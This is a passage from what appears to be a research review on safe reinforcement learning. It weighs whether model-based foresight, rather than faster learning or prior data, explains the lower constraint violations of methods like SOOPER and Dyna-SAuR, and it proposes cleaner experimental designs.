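Wendl and colleagues provide better evidence for foresight. All the methods in their main comparison had the same kind of model and the same starting policy, but only SOOPER stayed within the cost budget on all five tasks. Faster learning and prior knowledge were therefore not enough, and the safety mechanism, which predicts the cost of continuing, made a difference. But the comparison included no model-free method, so it can't show whether a learned safety critic would have done just as well.

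Eisele and colleagues' experiment comes closer to answering that question. Dyna-SAuR failed far less often than Infoprop-Dyna, which had the same data and a similar model. But Infoprop-Dyna had no safety objective, so the comparison does not separate the effect of specifying which states count as failures from the effect of using the model to avoid them.

The comparison with DH-RL does not have that problem, because DH-RL also trains a safety filter to avoid failures, but from real steps instead of predicted ones. DH-RL also failed far more often than Dyna-SAuR, though its older way of describing the filter may be part of the reason. Training DH-RL with the newer form would show how much of the difference is due to the model.

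Thananjeyan and colleagues made a more controlled comparison between two versions of their Recovery RL method. Both versions used the same recorded violations and differed mainly in how they chose emergency actions. The version that planned with a model did much better at lifting blocks, which suggests that prediction can help even when both agents have the same prior knowledge, at least on some tasks.

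A more complete experiment would test methods with and without a model, each with and without the starting data. All four groups would have the same definition of danger, tuning effort and number of steps. If the model-based groups had fewer violations per step than the model-free groups at the same level of skill, both with and without the starting data, faster learning and prior knowledge could not explain the difference. None of the comparisons above includes all four groups.

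Researchers could also train two agents on the same model-predicted trajectories, but label the predicted catastrophes for only one of them. Both would still receive a penalty for real catastrophes. Thomas and colleagues' comparison of SMBPO with plain MBPO is similar, except that plain MBPO received no penalty for real catastrophes either.

The simplest test is to vary how far ahead the agent looks while keeping its data and model the same. If foresight prevents violations, they should rise sharply once the agent can't look far enough ahead to stop in time. If the advantage comes from faster learning or prior knowledge, how far it looks should matter much less. Xu and colleagues ran a small version of this test with a sliding puck, and looking further ahead made a difference only when the puck couldn't stop immediately.
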